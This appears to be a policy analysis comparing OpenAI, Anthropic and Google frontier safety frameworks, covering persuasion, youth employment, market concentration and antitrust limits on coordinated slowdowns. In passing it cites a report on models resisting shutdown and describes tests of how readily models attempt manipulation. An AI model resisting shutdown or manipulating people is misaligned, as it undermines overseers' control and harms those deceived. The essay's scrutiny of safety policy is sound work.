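- **Severe.** The harm could plausibly reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people by using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
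- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Under OpenAI's definition, economic damage alone can make a harm severe. But OpenAI does not explain whose losses count, over what period, or whether other people's gains offset them. OpenAI says it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on its other safety work for lesser harms.

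A risk can also fall outside the tracked categories for reasons unrelated to its size. A nuclear weapon would easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research topic rather than a tracked category, because governments classify much of the relevant expertise and a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material. For research topics, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons, but no test result in this area would require it to hold back a model.

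The measurability criterion makes sense for an if-then commitment, since a threshold nobody can test for would never trigger anything. It also means that leaving a risk out of a framework is poor evidence that the risk is small.

OpenAI applies the criteria more loosely to AI self-improvement. A model that speeds up research could harm people indirectly, if new abilities arrived faster than the company could notice and control them. OpenAI calls this risk "potentially irremediable". Someone who wanted to add another indirect harm could argue for the same looser reading.

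Anthropic uses a definition and a list of thresholds instead of a test. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no figures and intends the words in their plain meaning. A sudden collapse of employment across many countries could count as destabilization in that sense, but the policy doesn't cover it because none of Anthropic's thresholds describes it.

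Anthropic writes that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important and addresses them through its Usage Policy and societal impacts research. It wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. That focus is reasonable, but the Usage Policy and the research serve different purposes from the RSP. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers. For example, Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes a revision, effective 12 November 2026, that forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Such rules can stop customers from misusing Claude but do little about harms that arise when they use it as intended. Researchers may discover those harms, but their findings don't oblige Anthropic to delay a release.

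Google relies most on its own judgement. It considers a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, and has concluded that significant or severe risks may be most likely in the four domains its framework covers. It promises to keep looking for others and leaves the remaining risks to practices that follow its AI Principles. It does not define severe harm numerically. It also does not list the risks it considered and rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google rejected a missing risk or never examined it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, describes the update as an improvement overall but finds the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

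### Four harms under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks biological weapons and has excluded persuasion, so those two columns of the next table show its own decisions. It does not discuss the harms in the other two columns, so the verdicts there are interpretations of its published wording.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Large-scale job loss | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
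| Plausible | Meets | Meets | Meets | Arguable failure |
| Measurable | Meets | Arguable failure | Arguable failure | Clear failure |
| Severe | Meets | Arguable failure | Arguable failure | Arguable failure |
| Net new | Meets | Arguable failure | Arguable failure | Arguable failure |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets | Arguable failure | Clear failure | Arguable failure |

Biological weapons fit the criteria best. OpenAI can test whether a model helps with each stage of making one, and an attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could respond. A risk is "net new" if the same kind of person could not have caused the harm at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Biological weapons generally meet this criterion when the maker is a novice, even though states made them long before AI.

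Whether mass persuasion fails each of the criteria for inclusion is open to dispute. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's attitude, but that doesn't show that the model could cause thousands of deaths. Calling the harm severe requires assuming that the persuaded people then do something disastrous, such as refusing a vaccine during an epidemic. Propagandists reached millions of people before 2021, but they couldn't hold a tailored conversation with each of them. Beliefs usually change slowly enough for others to respond, but a model that could convince almost anyone could also convince the people responsible for organising the response.

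Job loss could arguably count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. If five million workers each lost a job that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion a year in wages, which is within OpenAI's range. But their employers would save the same amount, and OpenAI does not say whether to subtract it. Job loss is also hard to measure by testing a model. A test can show that a model can do an accountant's tasks, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on prices, reliability, regulation and the demand for accounting.

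OpenAI's criterion concerns the outcome "as described", so whether job loss is "net new" depends on the description. Mass unemployment is not new, since recessions have put millions of people out of work without AI, but software that does most office work for a small fraction of a salary would be new. Whoever writes the description therefore has a good deal of control over the answer.

Job loss clearly fails the fifth criterion. A dismissed worker feels the loss at once, but the total becomes severe only as many employers make similar decisions, which leaves some time to react. Governments can also pay benefits, fund retraining or redistribute income. These measures may work badly, but they are feasible, which is all that OpenAI's criterion requires of a remedy.

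Market concentration clearly fails the measurability criterion, because a capability test examines a model, whereas a firm's dominance also depends on its rivals, its customers and its access to chips and capital. The causal path from a model's abilities to the harm is disputable for the same reason. Overcharging across a whole economy could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if higher prices count as damage. Monopolies are old, although one firm supplying much of an economy's intellectual work would be new. Competition authorities can usually remedy concentration by blocking mergers and breaking up companies, but they might not be able to if one developer used automated research to build a lead that nobody could close.

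A risk must meet all five criteria to be covered. Job loss and market concentration each clearly fail at least one, so they are excluded no matter how much damage they do. Persuasion does not clearly fail any, and OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about whether to cover it.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk category. A model reached the Critical level if it could produce content that convinced almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

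OpenAI's own, narrower explanation is that its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples of its own work on them, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body for labelling the origin of digital content, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

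After OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it continued to address the risk by other means. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, campaign politically or lobby. It also investigates influence operations and studies how models affect users' emotional well-being. These measures may reduce harm, but OpenAI no longer had a written duty to test each major model for persuasion, publish the result and hold back a model that was too persuasive.

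thezvi criticizes the change in detail in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He argues mainly that society could not cope with a model that reached the old Critical threshold for persuasion, even with warning, and that a preparedness framework exists to track such dangers long before they become real. He concedes that other teams can handle moderate persuasion risks.

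The criticism is strongest for extreme persuasion and weaker for ordinary disinformation, where labelling and investigations can help. OpenAI's decision is also hard to reconcile with its research topics, which it created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion seems to fit that description as well as some of the dangers OpenAI did include.

Google, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of interactions, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the level put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. In Axios' *Google AI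 risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative described a new suite of evaluations that includes human participants.

In a further study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then assigned them randomly to three conditions: a comparison without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model with such an instruction. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and checked whether participants' behaviour had also changed. They assessed both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. This answers the objection that persuasion cannot be measured, but the study does not show how much persuasion would cause severe harm.

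Google still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Google does not list the high-stakes contexts or say how large a change in belief would count as substantial, so it has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model has reached the level.

The two companies seem to share much of their reasoning about manipulation, though they reach different decisions. Google writes that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society has workable defences against it. Much the same considerations count against persuasion under OpenAI's fifth criterion and in its argument about society-wide solutions. Google, however, uses them to decide how strong its safeguards should be. It recommends protecting the weights of a highly manipulative model against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and rejects stricter security that would substantially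 hinder innovation. A company can therefore respond to a slow, partly remediable harm with lighter duties instead of excluding it from the framework.

### Employment, wages, competition and market power in the texts

A search of the three current texts for employment, wages, competition and market power found no threshold, test or safeguard for any of them. The closest matches were mostly ordinary words used for something else.

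OpenAI's framework includes "economic damage" in its definition of severe harm, and it uses the phrase "other systems available on the market" when discussing how rival models affect the risk from OpenAI's own. It contains nothing about employment, wages, competition between firms or market power.

Google's text uses the word "market" only in "post-market monitoring", which means checking on a model after its release. It refers several times to "structural risks", which Google thinks automated research could heighten, but it does not define the term or give employment or market power as an example. Writers on AI governance often use the term for harms that come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, which could include concentrated markets.

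Anthropic discusses competitors at length, but only as rival developers whose progress and safeguards might affect its own decisions. It mentions its employees as people who can read Risk Reports and report breaches of the policy. The only passage that bears directly on the structure of the industry is a footnote asking whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses to try to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily.

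Anthropic comes closer to addressing concentrated power in its threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The phrase seems to refer more to rivalry between states than to dominance of a market. For now, Anthropic also limits its tests to AI research, so a model that transformed the energy industry would not cross the threshold on that ground alone.

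All three companies' frameworks discuss automating people's work, but only the work of AI researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for automated research, and Google has a level for a model that can fully automate any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Each company treats this ability as a warning that AI progress may become too fast to control. The same tests could give a company early evidence that a model can replace people in a well-paid occupation, but its framework would not require it to do anything for those people.

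## Labour effects and what a company framework could do about them

AI can change how many people have work, what they earn and how their employers treat them. The three companies' frameworks do not cover these effects. A company could add them to its criteria, which raises the question of whether doing so could help workers.

The argument that it could not has four premises:

1. Jobs disappear because many customers adopt AI, not because one model crosses a line.
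2. A developer earns more when its product replaces paid work.
3. If a developer holds back a model, customers can use a rival's.
4. The main remedies, such as unemployment insurance, taxes, retraining and bargaining rights, belong to the state.

### How far the argument holds

One customer could carry out a biological attack, but it takes thousands of employers to change a labour market. A framework could still set a capability threshold for labour effects, because a developer can test whether a model can do the work. Finding a safeguard is harder. A filter can block requests for help with a pathogen while still letting the model answer a medical student's questions. But an employer who stops hiring junior accountants may send a model the same requests as one who keeps them and takes on more clients, and a filter could not distinguish between the two.

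A developer loses little revenue by refusing to help terrorists, but it would give up much of its market if it refused to do work that employers now pay people to do. Protecting jobs conflicts only partly with earning revenue, because customers also pay for tools that make their staff better at their jobs.

The same incentive affects what developers say about employment. Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Jacobs also cites economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks developers have strong incentives to market AI as transformative. A warning about mass unemployment is also a claim that the product works, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept limits on its sales.

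Competition is a problem for every threshold, but especially for one based on labour effects, because employers can openly buy a rival's model instead. If the leading developer held back a model, it might delay some job losses until others caught up. Some measures are useful even if rivals don't adopt them. For example, a report from Anthropic on which tasks its customers automate would be useful even if OpenAI published nothing.

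The strongest argument for leaving labour effects out of company frameworks is that governments hold most of the remedies. A developer can pay for training courses, but it cannot levy a tax, extend unemployment benefit or give workers a right to bargain over new software. It also cannot set rules for all employers, as California did in 2026 when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. But governments need to know when to use their remedies and for whom, and developers have some of that information.

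By this argument, a company can do little about job loss by withholding a model, but it may still be able to help others prepare. How urgently they need to prepare depends partly on what AI has already done to employment, which economists dispute.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

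From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and the researchers found no evidence of job losses across the whole economy.

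The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rose where they mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. In one comparison, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. It is unclear which figure is better. Graduates may have done badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach.

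The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give very similar figures for professional, information and financial services. In other sectors, some young people may have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few very small businesses.

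Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, asked whether new graduates were out of work altogether. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the previous four summers. Unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

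Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but does not appear in the payroll figures for programmers. The household survey also has small samples for narrow groups, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu stress that their findings "do not rule out larger effects in the future", according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*.

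### Remote work as a rival explanation

Employers may be hiring fewer juniors for reasons other than AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that the main reason is remote work, which makes inexperienced staff harder to supervise and train. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

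The two explanations are hard to separate because they concern mostly the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. When they considered each factor alone, a difference of two standard deviations in exposure predicted that the junior share of an occupation's new hires would fall by around 5 percentage points more by 2025. When they included both factors together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

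The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes New York Fed research that also linked graduate unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

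Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and their 18-point difference fell only to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Other critics, including economists at Google, blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but allowing for interest rates left the payroll result almost unchanged.

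Deming combines the two explanations by suggesting that remote work may have broken junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, there may be no clean way to separate the effect of remote work from that of AI.

There is fairly good evidence that young people have become less likely to get certain jobs, but poor evidence on how much of this is due to AI. The cause matters because employers can respond to problems with remote work by training remote staff better, whereas Lambert and Schindler think more dramatic policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause. These studies cannot predict how many jobs AI will replace as it improves. They also do not show which developer's models employers were using, so no company can use them to estimate its share of the harm.

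### What developers know and what they publish

Better data on how workplaces use AI would help separate the two causes, and the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* includes a call to make collecting it the priority. Developers already have much of this data because their customers' requests pass through their systems. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists providing usage data for labour-market analysis among the tasks that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for.

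Ball proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers, who would then be protected from some lawsuits. Although he is sympathetic to private governance, his scheme mainly addresses physical harm and loss of property. The only labour measure on his list of possible safeguards is supplying information.

Anthropic already supplies some usage data through its Economic Index, which estimates how requests to Claude are spread across the tasks of different occupations, and whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index's March and September 2025 and January and April 2026 releases for their most direct evidence of how AI might affect hiring.

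No level of automation recorded in the index triggers any action, and the RSP does not oblige Anthropic to keep publishing the index. It covers only Anthropic's customers, and their requests to Claude do not show whether an employer has cut a job. The index would be much more useful to a labour ministry if Anthropic had to publish it on fixed dates, in a form that other developers also used.

Anthropic has also studied employment directly. According to Digital Applied (2026), its March 2026 study found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and insulated workers. It also found a 14% drop, only marginally significant, in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that could embarrass it, but the study does not commit it to anything.

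Anthropic's Economic Futures programme supports research and policy discussion on AI's economic effects, and OpenAI has published economic proposals. These efforts may help governments write better laws. But a research grant doesn't oblige the company to do anything about its future releases, and a policy proposal leaves that duty to whichever government adopts it.

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark that compares models with professionals on economically valuable tasks, is closer to a trigger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which AI systems matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. OpenAI could run such a test before release, as it does for biological weapons capabilities, but its Preparedness Framework ties no action to a GDPval score.

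Developers could also use their contracts to require business customers to consult staff before automating jobs, but they would rarely see enough of a customer's staffing decisions to enforce this. Consultation would also do little for young people the employer never hires, and the payroll evidence suggests that they are the ones losing out. Giving governments notice before release would be more practical, because a developer controls its release dates and has its own test results.

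A company may still be right to leave employment out of its catastrophe policy. Staff who must decide whether a model could help make a pathogen need clear tests, and a disputed employment statistic would distract them. But a document with a narrow scope can still cover jobs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) removed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the *International AI Safety Report* but kept labour-market impacts. Their report is meant to inform governments, not to determine whether a model is released, so it can cover slow and uncertain harms more easily than a safety framework can. Keeping frameworks narrow is therefore a good reason to put employment in a separate document, but not a reason to leave commitments out of that document.

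### A draft commitment on employment

Suppose a company wanted to treat employment in the same way as biological weapons. It might write:

> If, for three consecutive months, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is at least 20% below the level needed to keep pace with less exposed occupations, the company will not release a more capable model until it publishes a plan to reduce the harm.

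This has a measure, a threshold and an action. The measure is the one used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who update the underlying results monthly in a public set of indicators. The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and at that rate it would have reached the 20% threshold around September 2026.

The first problem is choosing a measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally emphasised a 13% decline for July 2025, a figure that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. They later chose a simpler comparison, which gives a 15% decline for the same month. That choice was reasonable for researchers, but it would have moved the company two percentage points closer to its threshold with no further job losses. A company that used the American Community Survey instead might conclude that it was far from the threshold.

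Unemployment is a more familiar measure, but it changes with the seasons. Jacobs reports that unemployment among US graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. Fairlie and Wu show that graduate unemployment is usually higher in summer, when new graduates are looking for work. A fixed threshold of 8% could therefore stop releases in August and allow them again by spring, regardless of AI's effect on jobs.

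The draft also doesn't specify a cause, so the company would have to hold back a model even if remote work were responsible for the gap. If the draft added "because of AI", nobody could say when the condition had been met, and a company that had to wait for proof might never have to act. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites the European Central Bank's view that existing evidence does not yet allow anyone to attribute the weakness in youth employment specifically to generative AI or remote work.

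Even a correct trigger would come late. By the time the gap reached 20%, employers would have built existing models into their work, and holding back the next model would not remove them. The trigger could also come too early to show the net effect, because, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues, job losses show up before job creation. Customers who wanted a better model could buy one from a rival, so the company would lose revenue while doing little for young people without jobs.

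A better draft would use a test the company can run before release and an action that still works if rivals do nothing:

> If a new model matches professionals on at least half of the test tasks for any occupation, the company will give the results to the labour ministry 90 days before general release. It will then publish monthly data on how customers use its models in that occupation.

This version does not require anyone to prove that AI has already destroyed jobs. The ministry could use the warning to plan retraining or check whether hiring was falling. The usage data would help researchers separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The company would give up some of its lead over competitors but would not have to abandon the product.

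The remaining weaknesses are more ordinary. Some warnings would be false alarms, because a model may pass a test and still be too unreliable or expensive for employers to use. The company would choose the test tasks, and it could make the threshold harder to reach by choosing difficult ones. It could also drop the commitment if the 90 days began to look expensive. The warning would not help workers if the ministry did nothing with it.

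## Market concentration and what a company framework could do about it

A company that gives a labour ministry 90 days' warning of a new model loses some of its lead over competitors. Preventing market concentration, in which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input it needs, might require a company to give up its lead altogether. OpenAI's criteria would exclude this harm because nobody can measure it by testing a model. Even under looser criteria, the company would have to limit its own success, and it could not easily agree with rivals to do the same because competition law restricts such agreements.

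### Market power and political power

Worries about concentrated power in AI can be economic or political. In a concentrated market, a few AI companies could raise prices, choose who gets the best models and keep challengers out. The political danger is that a small group could use AI to take over a government. People who seize power normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, but AI could do some of their work. Either danger can arise without the other, since a monopolist may want only profit and plotters might use a model that their company has never sold.

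Anthropic's policy partly addresses the political danger. It mentions disruption of the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research, and recommends that developers at that threshold guard against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic warns that a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products, and that an insider might modify a model without permission. But the safeguards against insiders are a recommendation to the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to use AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The search might reveal a plot, but if the chief executive were involved, someone would still need the authority to stop them.

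The policy contains very little about market power, and a company with a monopoly on AI models could comply with it in full. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, but only for consistency with the policy. If Anthropic justifies a risky decision partly by pointing to rivals' models, it must also describe what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could use either occasion to ask whether a deal shuts out a competitor, but the policy does not require this.

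### How concentrated the market is

Several forces favour large developers. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) point to the enormous computing power needed to train a frontier model, the growing scarcity of good data and the competition for talent. They add that most people use a single interface for everything, so a specialised model may find few users even if it is better at its task. Several of them work at Martian, which has an interest in routing requests among many models, so they have a reason to stress this problem.

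Young AI companies also depend on large technology companies for money and infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) describes a report in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that investments in AI by Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia might let them "shape these markets in their own interests". This was an early warning, not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

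Some of these investments are now large. According to a newsletter, AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, has rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and shares its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so it can profit when a competitor of its Gemini models does well.

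OpenAI's associate general counsel for antitrust, Haidee Schwartz, described the market in 2024 as highly competitive, with many developers, constant new features and falling costs for users. OpenAI benefits if regulators believe this, but some evidence supports her. At least four companies sell subscriptions to leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in June 2026, and Quirke and colleagues count thousands of specialised models on platforms such as Hugging Face.

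Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators considered any market scoring above 1,800 highly concentrated. A hypothetical market of four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If those four firms had 20% each and ten smaller firms had 2% each, the score would be 4 × 20² + 10 × 2² = 1,640, below the threshold. The score therefore depends heavily on which firms one counts, and sales figures may miss a business that runs a free open model on its own computers.

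Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs may be falling even faster, or investors may be funding discounts that will end once rivals have left the market. Frontier developers appear to compete with one another, but the money and infrastructure they depend on look more concentrated. Today's market shares are also a poor guide to the lead that automated research might one day give a single developer.

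### Why companies are poorly placed to limit their own advantage

Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has concentrated in AI. But if he turned customers away in response, most would probably go to a rival.

Anthropic has one commitment that could shrink its lead. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would give rivals time to catch up, and the commitment would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. But because the commitment is about safety, Anthropic could keep a lead of any size if it could show that its model was safe.

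Developers also have an argument for staying ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads others to copy its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

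This argument has some merit, since a company that falls far behind cannot study the most capable models from the inside. But it sets no limit on a company's growth, because more success always brings more influence. Any developer can also use it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Such claims would be easier to judge if companies said in advance how large a lead they needed and what they would do with it.

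Safeguards can widen the gap between firms when they limit a dangerous ability to trusted users. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central reports that members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any public system. Limiting access makes sense for security, because attackers could exploit the same flaws if everyone had the model, but it also gives members a powerful tool before their competitors get it.

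Governments sometimes ask for such restrictions. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Restricted access is therefore poor evidence of a commercial motive. Still, none of the three frameworks requires a company to treat competing businesses equally when choosing partners.

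### Joint slowdowns and competition law

A slowdown would hurt each company less if its rivals slowed down too, but in the United States an agreement to slow down together could be illegal. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

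The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. There is little legal risk if each company decides on its own, because there is no agreement, but the risk is much higher if they sign a formal one. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

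A pause is most likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who defects. But these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a good defence either. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

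Other lawyers see more room for cooperation. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and promote competition. He thinks the law protects such agreements as "ancillary restraints", limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented joint safety protocols as the goal and slower releases as a consequence.

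Companies can also break the law by agreeing on a safety standard that is too weak. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers could run a similar risk if they agreed to treat a common standard as a maximum.

An American court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate a slowdown in development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against the four companies. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that a collective slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI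 and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers will have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement. They may also need evidence that without it they would have had better models. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers claimed that Google's default search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals.

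### Requests for an antitrust exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

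OpenAI has said it doesn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to coordinate the pace of development as well as safety, so OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less about the law than it seems.

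Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

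These officials have a good case where companies only want to share information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could use the same approach to warn each other about new ways to defeat safeguards. But the statement doesn't settle whether developers may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

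Companies have also had less official guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the agencies began an inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department published AI guidance in December 2026, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as advice on how corporations should manage their own use of AI.

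Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One objected even to weighing safety against competition, arguing that the agencies lack the expertise and might then have to consider many other social goals. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes its experts anonymously and does not say how many held each view.

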